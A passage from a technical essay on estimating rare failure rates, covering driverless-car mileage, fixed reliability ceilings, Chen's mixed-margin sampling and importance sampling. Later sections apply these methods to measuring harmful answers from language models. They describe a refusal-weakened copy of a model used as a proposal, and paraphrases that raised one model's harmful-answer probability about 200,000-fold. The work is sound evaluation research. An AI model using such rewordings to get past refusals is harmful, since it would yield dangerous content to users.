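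θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − T)ⁿ].

If the developer is 90 percent confident of meeting a goal of one in 100 million, about 755,000 clean trials give 95 percent confidence in the one-in-a-million tolerance. With only 10 percent prior confidence, the number rises to 5.2 million. The rule of three requires 3.0 million, so the 90 percent prior reduces the testing needed if it is well founded. This prior can't support a claim stricter than the one-in-100-million goal, however many clean trials are run.

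### How many miles a driverless car needs

The natural standard of comparison for driverless cars is the human driver. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on US roads. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe. If there were no deaths, the rule of three gives 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

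Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent takes far longer. It requires observing (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. The last row below gives the mileage needed for an 80 percent chance of showing, at 95 percent confidence, that the cars are safer than human drivers if their true death rate is 20 percent lower.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
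|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Failure-free miles to show a rate no worse than human | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate the rate within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If the cars were only 5 percent safer, demonstrating a lower death rate would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety by test-driving before release. Strigini, quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), defends their reasoning for cases where accident-free mileage is the only evidence.

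Zhao and colleagues also take other evidence into account, as prior confidence in the car's safety. With 90 percent prior confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles without a death are enough to show that it is at least as safe as one. With 10 percent prior confidence, it takes 476 million. By their formula, a single death raises the 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. This is because the worst-case prior then assigns the 90 percent confidence to a rate so low that a death would be almost impossible, so the death counts heavily in favor of the alternative that the car is unsafe.

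Software updates also make old mileage weaker evidence. If an assessor is 99 percent sure that a new version is no worse than one with 69 million clean miles, Zhao and colleagues require another 19 million clean miles from the new version. At 80 percent, they require 170 million. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a change of season. The records also have to be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad's *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) studies a safety monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. If the log doesn't distinguish the two, even an assessor trying to be cautious can become dangerously overconfident.

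### What Waymo's mileage shows

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's driverless cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. The project later became Waymo, whose robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with those expected from human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. The table below gives approximate counts derived from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and the last column shows the result of applying Kalra and Paddock's precision formula to them.

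| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Relative margin on Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 14% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 22% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | over 100% |

There are enough injury crashes of any severity to show an improvement and to measure Waymo's own rate within 20 percent. Airbag crashes fall just short of the 96 events needed for that precision. Waymo's rate of serious crashes is poorly known, but the comparison with human drivers is still convincing. The 95 percent interval around three crashes runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true rate could be almost three times the estimate. Even 8.8 is far below the human figure of 58, and if that figure is right, the reduction is at least about 85 percent.

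Deaths are still too rare for their rate to be tested. Waymo's mileage is slightly below the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock require if there are no deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Results for the combined category of serious injury or death don't show how well a system prevents deaths, because it could prevent most serious injuries without preventing deaths at the same rate. Results for single cities can also mislead. Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 over the same distance, and would have none about 15 percent of the time.

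The size of the reduction depends on the human benchmark. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32 percent of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the benchmark to match. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The benchmark also depends on whether it counts crashes or vehicles. In 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles driven in the US, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one. Waymo counts vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers. Comparing its vehicle rate with the human crash rate would make its cars look much worse than they are. Its benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, and its total combines the mileage of successive software versions.

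An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans, over roughly 50 million miles. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception, but Waymo's own comparison shows 84 percent fewer injury crashes there. So the overall advantage seems secure, but its size in any one city is less certain.

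### Fixed ceilings and human baselines

The aviation target is a fixed ceiling, like the developer's one in a million. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, also sets fixed ceilings, for four safety integrity levels. The strictest, SIL 4, allows less than one dangerous failure per 10,000 demands for a system that acts only when called on, such as an emergency shutdown, and fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour for a system that runs continuously. By the rule of three, the shutdown system needs 30,000 demands without a dangerous failure, which may be practical, while the continuous system needs 300 million hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4 but also says that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

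British nuclear guidelines dealt with this by never letting designers assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993). A plant that needed more safety had to get it from separate protection. But their 2011 article reports that the protection system of a proposed British reactor had a failure limit of 10⁻⁹ per demand, a hundred times stricter than the limit for its counterpart 20 years earlier.

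Comparison with human drivers is a relative requirement because it limits the ratio of the car's failure rate to the human rate. The amount of driving needed to prove it depends heavily on that ratio, so Waymo's large reduction in serious crashes is easy to establish, while a 5 percent reduction in deaths would be nearly impossible to establish. The human rate also changes over time. US drivers had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car that only matched them would have had a death rate 59 percent higher than that of drivers in 2013.

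Matching humans may also be a low standard. At 25 miles per hour, the 2013 death rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 270 times the aviation ceiling. The two rates count different events, though, and a catastrophic aircraft failure can kill hundreds. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that releasing imperfect cars early could save more lives overall if they improved faster as a result, but that a crash could turn the public against the industry. Waymo uses a safety case, a structured argument backed by test evidence, to decide whether a car is safe enough to release. It compares crash data with the human rate only afterwards, to check that decision.

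## A criterion that accepts either margin

An absolute margin suits a fixed ceiling, provided it is small compared with the ceiling, while a relative margin suits a comparison with human drivers. But a developer doesn't know before the test whether the true failure rate p is one in a thousand or one in a trillion, and each margin becomes wasteful somewhere in that range. The engineer Xinjia Chen has worked since 2007 on a requirement that avoids the waste. Chen (2019), in *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling*, asks for an estimate p̂ that is within ε_a of the true rate or within a fraction ε_r of it, with confidence 1 − δ:

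P(|p̂ − p| < ε_a or |p̂ − p| < ε_r · p) > 1 − δ.

An error below at least one of the two margins is below the larger one, so this mixed criterion can also be written |p̂ − p| < max(ε_a, ε_r · p). The margins are equal at the crossover rate, p = ε_a/ε_r. The absolute margin is larger below that rate, and the relative margin is larger above it.

Suppose the developer with a tolerance T of one in a million chooses ε_a = 5 × 10⁻⁷ (half of T), δ = 0.05, and ε_r = 0.5, the loosest relative margin that McGrath and Burke recommend. The crossover rate is then 10⁻⁶, equal to T. If the true rate is one in 100,000, the estimate has to be within 50 percent of it. If the true rate is one in a billion, the estimate can be too high by almost 500 times the true rate and still meet the criterion.

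### Either margin or both

A stricter developer might require both margins at once, so that the error has to be below the smaller of the two. Below the crossover rate, the relative margin is smaller, and meeting it takes about 1.96²/(ε_r² · p) trials at 95 percent confidence, which grows without limit as p falls. Above the crossover rate, the absolute margin is smaller, and meeting it takes about 1.96² · p/ε_a² trials, which grows as p rises.

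| True rate p | Error allowed under "either" | Error allowed under "both" | Approximate trials for "both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 billion |
| 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 154 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 million |
| 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 154 million |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 billion |

Requiring both margins therefore increases the testing needed as failures become rarer. A system that fails once in 100 million requests would need a hundred times as much testing as one that fails once in a million.

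If either margin is enough, the crossover rate is the hardest to estimate. Below it, the typical error √(p/n) shrinks as p falls, while the allowed error stays the same. Above it, the allowed error grows in proportion to p, but the typical error grows only with the square root of p. A test large enough for the crossover rate is therefore large enough for every other rate, so the developer can choose the number of trials without guessing p. If p is below ε_a, an estimate of zero would meet the criterion without any test, but the developer still has to run the trials because nothing else would show that p is that low.

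### The cost of an absolute margin

The usual sample size for an absolute margin comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For trials that either fail or pass, the two-sided form in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* becomes

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε_a) ≤ 2 · e^(−2nε_a²).

Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε_a²).

For the running example, this is 7.4 × 10¹² trials, or about 74,000 times the traffic of the whole period. The number is so large because the formula doesn't use p. It has to work even for a system that fails half the time, where the variance of a single trial is 1/4. At a failure rate of one in a million, the variance is 250,000 times smaller.

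Chen describes the formula as the gold standard for risk evaluation. Programs such as PRISM and UPPAAL use it to estimate the risks of engineered systems by simulation. It is a sensible choice when ε_a is a few percent, but it squares ε_a, so each tenfold reduction in the margin multiplies the number of trials by a hundred.

### Counting failures instead of trials

No fixed number of trials n can guarantee a relative margin at every failure rate p. Chen (2007), in *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means*, makes this point for cases where p has no known lower limit. Whatever n the developer chooses, p could be so far below 1/n that the test would almost certainly find no failures, and an estimate of zero can't meet a relative margin. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for the odds p/(1 − p),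 which nearly equal p when failures are rare.

J. B. S. Haldane described a way around this in 1945, which statisticians call inverse binomial sampling. The tester decides in advance how many failures to wait for and runs trials until they have appeared. Fixing the number of failures fixes the relative precision, and waiting for r failures takes r/p trials on average.

The remaining problem is how many failures to wait for. Paul Dagum, Richard Karp, Michael Luby and Sheldon Ross gave the first complete recipe. Huber (2022), in *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables*, sets it out in three steps, with a small change to the final formula:

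1. Calculate k = 1 + (1 + ε_r) · 4(e − 2) · ln(2/δ)/ε_r², rounded up.
2. Run trials until the kth failure.
3. Divide k − 1 by the total number of trials.

The wait for each failure averages 1/p trials, with a standard deviation also close to 1/p, so the average of k waits has a relative standard error of about 1/√k, whatever p is. According to *Principled Network Reliability Approximation* (2018), no other method for yes-or-no outcomes could reduce the number of trials by more than a constant factor. Dagum and his co-authors also designed a multistage version for scores anywhere between 0 and 1, such as a judge's rating of how harmful an answer is. It begins with a rough estimate, accurate to within 50 percent, and uses it to plan the rest of the run. *Optimal Monte Carlo Estimation of Belief Network Inference* (2013) reports that the number of samples this version needs is also within a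 small constant factor of the minimum possible.

A constant factor can still be expensive when each failure takes a million trials to find. Chen found a gap in the proof by Dagum and his co-authors. He then proved that a smaller number of failures is enough, which also rescues their guarantee. His threshold is

(1 + ε_r) · ln(2/δ) / ((1 + ε_r) · ln(1 + ε_r) − ε_r).

Huber's own method, the Gamma Bernoulli Approximation Scheme (GBAS), improves on this by replacing each trial with a random length of time. The total time until the kth failure then follows a known distribution, and the relative error behaves in exactly the same way at every value of p. A computer can therefore find the smallest k that works. (Huber's newer two-stage method is faster still for common events, but the speedup is at most 1/(1 − p), which is nothing for rare ones.)

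*Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (Mendo and Hernando, 2008) gives the fewest failures that any method stopping after a fixed number of failures can require for a given margin and confidence. It also gives an estimator that achieves this minimum for most margins of practical interest. For a margin of 40 percent at 90 percent confidence, this estimator needs 16 failures, while Chen's earlier result requires 46. Ten failures are enough to put an estimate within a factor of 1.88 of the true rate with 95 percent confidence. For the running example's margin of 50 percent at 95 percent confidence, the four methods require the following:

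| Method | Failures needed | Average trials at p = T | Average trials at p = T/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dagum and co-authors | 65 | 65 million | 65 billion |
| Chen's formula | 52 | 52 million | 52 billion |
| Huber's GBAS | 17 | 17 million | 17 billion |
| Mendo and Hernando | 14 | 14 million | 14 billion |

The best method reduces the number of trials needed by almost a factor of five, but that number still rises as failures become rarer. If the failure rate is a thousandth of the tolerance, observing even 14 failures takes 140 times the period's traffic, and the run never ends if the system never fails. Chen (2008) observes in *A Theory of Truncated Inverse Sampling* that almost every practitioner sets a maximum number of trials. The mixed criterion determines how large that maximum has to be and what the developer can conclude on reaching it.

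### A path leaving a rectangle

Chen's sample size for the mixed criterion is

L = ε_r / ((1 + ε_r) · ln(1 + ε_r) − ε_r) × ln(2/δ) / ε_a.

It holds whenever ε_a is smaller than ε_r and the crossover rate is a little under one half, which is always true for rare failures. The formula follows from a standard result, the Chernoff bound, which limits the chance that an estimate is too high by a fraction ε_r:

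P(p̂ ≥ (1 + ε_r) · p) ≤ e^(−np · ((1 + ε_r) · ln(1 + ε_r) − ε_r)).

L comes from setting the right side to δ/2, substituting the crossover rate for p, and solving for n. The other δ/2 covers estimates that are too low, which are less likely. Unlike Hoeffding's inequality, the Chernoff bound depends on p, so it can be tighter for rare events, which have low variance.

For the running example, the first fraction is 4.62 and the second is 7.38 million, so L is about 34.1 million trials. That is roughly a third of the period's traffic and 216,000 times fewer trials than Hoeffding's formula requires. A simpler but slightly larger version of the formula, 2.59 · ln(2/δ)/(ε_a · ε_r), gives 38.2 million. In this version, the number of trials is inversely proportional to the product of the two margins, so halving the absolute margin doubles the number of trials, whereas Hoeffding's formula would quadruple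 it.

Chen gives another example with ε_a at one in a million and 99.9 percent confidence. Hoeffding's formula requires 3.8 trillion trials. Allowing a relative error of 1 percent as an alternative reduces this by a factor of about 2,500, and allowing 10 percent reduces it by a factor of about 25,000. The reductions are large because a relative error of 1 percent, though a very strict standard for a failure rate, is far looser than an absolute error of one in a million when failures are common.

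A bad system doesn't need all 34.1 million trials. Chen's stopping rule can be drawn as a path on a graph, with the number of trials along the horizontal axis and the number of failures up the vertical one. The path starts in the bottom left corner. Each trial moves it one step to the right, and each failure also moves it one step up. The developer draws a rectangle from that corner before the test, with width L and height

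W = (ε_a/ε_r + ε_a) · L,

and stops as soon as the path leaves the rectangle. The estimate is the number of failures divided by the number of trials at that moment, or the slope of the straight line from the corner to the exit point.

In the running example, W is 51.1, so the path leaves through the top at the 52nd failure. Chen's formula requires the same number of failures for a relative margin alone, and ε_a has no effect on it. Once 52 failures appear, the developer has enough to estimate the rate within 50 percent. If the path reaches the right-hand side first, failures are rare enough for the estimate to meet the absolute margin instead. Making ε_a smaller stretches the rectangle to the right, and as ε_a approaches zero, the right-hand side disappears and the rule becomes inverse binomial sampling.

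A system with a failure rate of one in a thousand reaches the failure limit after about 52,000 trials on average, and one with a rate of one in 100,000 after about 5.2 million. A system with a failure rate of T almost always uses the full 34.1 million trials. Unlike stopping on a good result, stopping at the failure limit does not weaken the guarantee, because the developer fixes the limits on failures and trials in advance and Chen's theorem covers every sequence of results within them.

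Very good systems, unlike bad ones, always have to complete the run. *Estimating the Parameters of Binomial and Poisson Distributions via Multistage Sampling* (Chen, 2008) lets them stop early by checking the results at several planned points. At each check, the tester calculates the range of true rates for which the estimate would meet the mixed criterion. The test ends if the data make rates outside this range, on either side, sufficiently implausible. With ten planned checks that share the error probability equally, a system with no failures could stop at the first check, after 12 million trials. A borderline system might need about 55 million, because each check has to meet a stricter standard. *A New Framework of Multistage Estimation* (Chen, 2008) avoids some of the extra trials by computing the true confidence of the whole plan and loosening the checks until that confidence is only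 just high enough.

### Exact minimum sample sizes

Chen's formula gives a safe test size, but one larger than necessary, because the Chernoff bound overstates the chance of a bad estimate. The chance of meeting the criterion depends on p, which could take infinitely many values, but *Exact Computation of Minimum Sample Size for Estimation of Binomial Parameters* (Chen, 2007) proves that this chance is always lowest at one of a finite set of rates: the ends of the range, the crossover rate, and the rates at which some possible result k/n lies exactly on the edge of the margin. A computer can therefore find the smallest sufficient test by checking these rates for increasing values of n until the criterion holds at all of them. The table shows some of Chen's results at 95 percent confidence.

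| Absolute margin ε_a | Trials for the absolute margin alone | Trials for either margin, with ε_r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 391 | 391 |
| 0.01 | 9,651 | 3,501 |
| 0.005 | 38,501 | 7,401 |
| 0.001 | 960,501 | 38,501 |

In the first row, the relative margin makes no difference because the crossover rate is one half, which is already the hardest rate for an absolute margin. In the last row, it reduces the number of trials by a factor of 25. Nearly all of this saving comes from accepting either margin, since exact calculation only cuts the number of trials by about half. Hoeffding's formula gives 1.84 million trials for an absolute margin of 0.001, and Chen's formula gives about 76,000 for the mixed criterion, each about twice the exact minimum.

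An exact calculation for the running example would similarly cut the 34.1 million trials by about half. The number of rates to check grows with the size of the test, to almost 70 million for a test this large, but fewer than 7,000 remain if earlier tests have shown that p is below 10⁻⁴. *Exact Sample Size Methods for Estimating Parameters of Discrete Distributions* (Chen and Chen, 2012) extends the method to the Poisson distribution, which closely approximates counts of rare, independent failures.

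### From an estimate to a verdict

The mixed criterion concerns the accuracy of an estimate, but the developer also has to decide whether to deploy. If the criterion holds and the estimate is too low, there are two possibilities. The shortfall p − p̂ may be less than ε_a, in which case p is below p̂ + ε_a. Or it may be less than ε_r · p, which rearranges to p < p̂/(1 − ε_r). The true rate is therefore below the larger of these two numbers, and the developer can accept the system if

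max(p̂ + ε_a, p̂/(1 − ε_r)) ≤ T.

The left side is the upper limit in Chen's multistage plan. A system whose failure rate is T or more can pass only if the estimate violates the mixed criterion, which happens with probability at most δ.

With the running example's margins, both terms give the same condition, p̂ ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the system passes with up to 17 failures in 34.1 million trials. If the developer wants only a verdict, the test can stop at the 18th failure, because the system can no longer pass. Continuing to the 52nd failure, or to the end of the run, also gives an estimate with a guaranteed margin.

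A developer could also apply the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound to the same data. This exact test passes up to 24 failures.

| Failures in 34.1 million trials | Estimate (per million) | Upper limit from the mixed criterion | Clopper-Pearson upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 17 | 0.50 | just under 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 24 | 0.70 | 1.41 | 0.99 |
| 25 | 0.73 | 1.47 | 1.02 |

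Part of the difference comes from guarding against estimates that are too high, which a verdict on safety doesn't require. The mixed criterion reserves half of the 5 percent error probability for these overestimates. An exact test that used only the other half would allow up to 22 failures. Replacing the exact probabilities with the Chernoff bound lowers that number to 19, and fixing the margins in advance lowers it by two more. Chen's formula makes the test large enough to control overestimates, which are more likely than underestimates of the same relative size, so the test is larger than underestimates require. The extra precision doesn't change the acceptance rule, which adds the same margins however many trials there are. The effect of fixed margins is clearest in the first row of the table, where the mixed criterion's limit is more than five times the exact bound.

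The derived rule is therefore much stricter than its stated 5 percent. A system whose failure rate is exactly T has about a 0.1 percent chance of passing it, compared with 4.5 percent for the exact test. But a system at T/2, half the failure rate the developer would accept, has only a 56 percent chance of passing the derived rule, compared with 96 percent for the exact test. If the only decision is whether to deploy, the exact test is clearly better.

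The developer can use Chen's rectangle to plan the run and report the estimate, then apply the exact test to decide whether the system passes. The test needs no extra trials, and the early stop doesn't affect the decision because a system with 52 failures would be rejected anyway. A verdict alone requires 31.4 million trials if a system at T/2 is to pass 95 percent of the time. Using both methods takes 34.1 million, about 9 percent more, and also gives the developer an estimate of the failure rate with a guaranteed margin.

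### What stays unknown below the crossover

An estimate of zero under the mixed criterion means the true rate is below 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 50 serious failures in the period on average. It does not distinguish a system that would cause 40 failures per period from one that would cause none in a thousand periods. The Clopper-Pearson bound on the same clean run is tighter, at about nine failures per period, but it also does not show how far below that the true rate might be.

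This uncertainty about the rate doesn't harm the decision as long as ε_a is small enough that every rate consistent with a good result is acceptable. If ε_a were larger than T, no system could pass the derived rule, even with no failures. Choosing how far below T to set ε_a is a policy decision as well as a statistical one.

Not knowing the rate more precisely becomes a problem if somebody uses the estimate for another purpose. If traffic grows to 10 billion requests in a period and the developer still accepts only 100 serious failures, the tolerance falls to 10⁻⁸. A margin of 5 × 10⁻⁷ is then 50 times the tolerance, which is too wide to be useful. Keeping the same proportions would require an absolute margin of 5 × 10⁻⁹ and a new test of 3.4 billion trials.

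Comparing two versions of a system is also risky. If the old version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁸ and the new one at 4 × 10⁻⁷, the update has made failures 40 times as frequent. Both versions are still acceptable, and both estimates can meet the criterion while ranking the versions in the wrong order. Comparing the raw counts directly would probably reveal the change, since the new version would have about 14 failures and the old one usually none, but the mixed criterion doesn't guarantee this.

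Absolute margins also add up across kinds of failure. Suppose the developer tests separately for 20 kinds of serious failure, such as leaked credentials and deleted databases, and finds none. Each rate could still be almost 5 × 10⁻⁷ under the mixed criterion. The total could then be nearly 10⁻⁵, or about 1,000 serious failures in the period, which is ten times the limit. The developer can avoid this by having the judge label a trial as a failure if any of the 20 kinds of failure occurs, and applying the criterion once to the combined rate.

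## Importance sampling from a less safe copy of the model

All the tests so far rely on failures occurring at their natural rate, which is about one per million trials for a system at the developer's tolerance T. Importance sampling makes failures more common. The developer draws trials from a different distribution, called the proposal, under which the system fails often, and then gives each failure less weight to correct for how much likelier the proposal made it.

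Let f(x) be the probability of outcome x in real use, g(x) its probability under the proposal, and h(x) the judge's label, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Each outcome has a weight w(x) = f(x)/g(x). After n trials from the proposal, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · h(xᵢ).

On average this is exactly right, because g cancels in the expected value of each term:

Σ g(x) · (f(x)/g(x)) · h(x) = Σ f(x) · h(x) = p.

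Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. Any proposal that gives some probability to every possible failure has this property, however badly chosen it is. But a single test can still be far from the average, and how far depends on the weights:

relative standard error = √((w̄/p − 1)/n),

where w̄ is the average weight of the failures that occur in real use. In direct sampling every weight is 1, which gives back √((1 − p)/(np)). Smaller weights mean a smaller error, down to w̄ = p, where the error vanishes. The ideal proposal achieves this by producing nothing but failures, in the same proportions as in real use. Every weight then equals p, and a single trial gives the exact answer. Nobody can use this proposal, because calculating its weights requires knowing p, but practical proposals try to come close to it.

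### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Suppose each trial either fails or succeeds, and the true failure rate is one in a million, but one in a thousand under the proposal. Failures are 1,000 times more common under the proposal, so each has a weight of 1/1,000. In 100,000 trials the developer should see about 100 failures, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.001/100,000, or one in a million, with a relative standard error of 10 percent. Direct sampling would take 100 million trials to reach the same relative error.

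Now suppose the system can fail in two ways. It leaks credentials in 0.5 of every million requests and deletes a database in 1.5 of every million, so its true failure rate is 2 in a million, twice the tolerance. The proposal makes leaks 1,000 times more common but leaves deletions as rare as before. In 200,000 trials, the developer should see about 100 leaks and 0.3 deletions. The chance of seeing no deletions is 74 percent. In that case, the estimate is about 0.5 in a million, with a measured relative standard error of 10 percent, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the system is well within the tolerance.

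The estimate is still unbiased, but most tests contain no deletion and give a quarter of the true rate. A single deletion has a weight of 1 and raises the estimate to about 5.5 in a million, so the remaining tests give nearly three times the true rate or more. The true relative standard error is 137 percent, which the developer can't detect from 100 leaks with identical weights. Direct sampling with 200,000 trials would be about as inaccurate, but it would most likely find no failures, and the developer would see from the upper bound of 15 in a million how little the test had established. Reducing the true relative standard error to 10 percent would take 37.5 million trials with this proposal and 50 million with direct sampling, so almost none of the thousandfold saving remains.

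Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that this error can be arbitrarily large and still go unnoticed. In their example, a system fails when a variable that follows a standard bell curve goes above 5 or below −4.5, and the proposal is centered on the upper threshold. The true failure rate is about 3.7 in a million, and most failures are on the lower side. A thousand trials would typically give an estimate of only 0.29 in a million, with a measured relative error of about 8 percent, because each trial has only about a 10⁻²¹ chance of landing in the lower region. Their remedy is to learn a region that contains every failure and estimate the probability of that whole region, so that the result may overstate the failure rate but won't understate it. The guarantee requires that making a failing scenario more extreme never makes it safe, and it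 is hard to see what that would mean for written answers.

Checking the measured variance is therefore not enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the measured variance will probably fall below any preset limit by a sample size that depends only on the limit, however poor the proposal is. The sample sizes in the proof are astronomically large, so the result shows a flaw in principle. They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total weight, but give a case where this fails. If one outcome has just over half the real probability and the proposal rarely draws it, the share looks small until that outcome appears.

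They also estimate how many trials are enough, using the ratio of a failure's probability among all real failures to its probability under the proposal. If the logarithm of this ratio stays close to its average over real failures, the required number of trials is roughly e raised to that average. In the example with leaks and deletions, the ratio is 500 for a leak and 500,000 for a deletion, and the formula gives about 89,000 trials. But the two ratios are too far apart for the formula to apply, and even 200,000 trials were far too few. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition that covers such cases: the number of trials must be very large compared with the ratio for almost every real failure. By that standard the developer needs far more than 500,000 trials, but can only work this out by already knowing that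 deletions happen.

### Harmful answers to one prompt

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Here an outcome x is an answer, and the proposal is a copy of the model altered to refuse less often. Both versions assign a known probability to each token, so the weight of an answer is the product, over all its tokens, of the original model's probability divided by the copy's. Small differences between the two versions compound over many tokens. If the copy makes every token of a 200-token answer 5 percent more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times more likely.

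Three settings control how far the copy departs from the original: the strength of the alteration, how much of the original's token probabilities to blend in, and the point at which the original takes over and finishes the answer. Tokens after that point have a ratio of 1, so they don't make the weights more uneven. A stronger alteration produces harmful answers more often, but the estimate becomes less accurate if the original would hardly ever give those answers.

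The best settings are those that bring the copy closest to the ideal proposal. Angell and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. They can't sample from the ideal proposal, so they generate k answers under randomly chosen settings and give each candidate setting φ a cross-entropy score:

−(1/k) · Σ w(xᵢ) · h(xᵢ) · log g_φ(xᵢ).

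Only harmful answers count towards a candidate's score, in proportion to their weights. The search chooses the candidate with the lowest score, which is the one that makes those weighted answers most likely. Scoring a candidate doesn't require generating new answers. The researchers run this search on a tenth of the prompts and use the chosen settings for all of them. The theory of Beh and colleagues supports this criterion, since a proposal must produce failures at least as often as the original model if it is closer to the ideal than that model is. However, a kind of harmful answer that never appears in the search can't affect any score, so the search can choose a proposal that misses it.

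Angell and colleagues' main experiment used the same 313 harmful requests and five open models as their repeated-sampling study. For each request, they compared an estimate from 1,000 weighted answers with one from 10,000 direct answers, and the two generally agreed. Across their experiments, they report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 weighted answers could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. They also tested two of the models on 40 harmless but leading prompts to measure flattery and invented facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, with the largest advantage where failures were rarest.

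The direct answers are a weak check on the smallest estimates. At a rate of one in a thousand, 10,000 answers contain about ten failures, so the 95 percent interval runs from 0.48 to 1.8 in a thousand. The comparison also leaves out requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. For one request to Phi-4, the weighted estimate is 5 × 10⁻¹², which is far too low for direct sampling to confirm.

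In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested the method against one of their own. They gave it 1,024 samples from Llama-3.1-8B and compared the results with 10,000 direct answers.

| Kind of request | Rate from direct sampling | Weighted estimate | Error | Harmful answers under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 31% | 2.3% |
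| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 44% | 1.9% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 129% | 0.4% |

Direct sampling with 1,024 answers would typically have been off by about 19, 16 and 62 percent. The weighted estimates may have done worse because, for two of the three kinds of request, the proposal produced harmful answers less often than the original model (last column). The results are therefore little evidence about how a well-chosen proposal would perform, but they show that accuracy depends heavily on the choice. A proposal that often produces failures can still give inaccurate estimates. On a story-writing task with a true rate of about one in 80,000, 45 percent of the samples from the proposal were failures, yet the estimates varied between runs by more than twice their average.

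A proposal chosen for one definition of failure can also give poor estimates for another. In another story-writing test, Liu and colleagues reused the weighted samples after lowering the score at which a story counted as toxic. The original estimate was within about 3 percent of the reference, but the new estimates were too low by 20, 36 and 58 percent as the cutoff fell. Their own method stayed much closer to the reference. It always samples from the original model and splits promising partial answers into several continuations. A developer who adds a new kind of failure to the judge's instructions should therefore choose a new proposal and repeat the test.

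Even an accurate estimate for one prompt may not hold for a slight rewording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. The paraphrases were not meant to get around the safety training. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ for the original wording to 0.19 for the worst paraphrase, a factor of about 200,000. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such jumps, but direct sampling confirmed the pattern. For 100 of the requests, they drew 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the worst paraphrase. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11 to 61 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 5 to 31 percent for Phi-4.

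### Near-perfect scores in arithmetic

Kim and colleagues apply importance sampling to the question instead of the answer. Their templates are school arithmetic problems with blanks for names and numbers, each with about 100,000 versions. The failures are spread very unevenly across these versions. In a problem about juggling balls, 82 percent of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b occurred when one of the fractions was 2/7.

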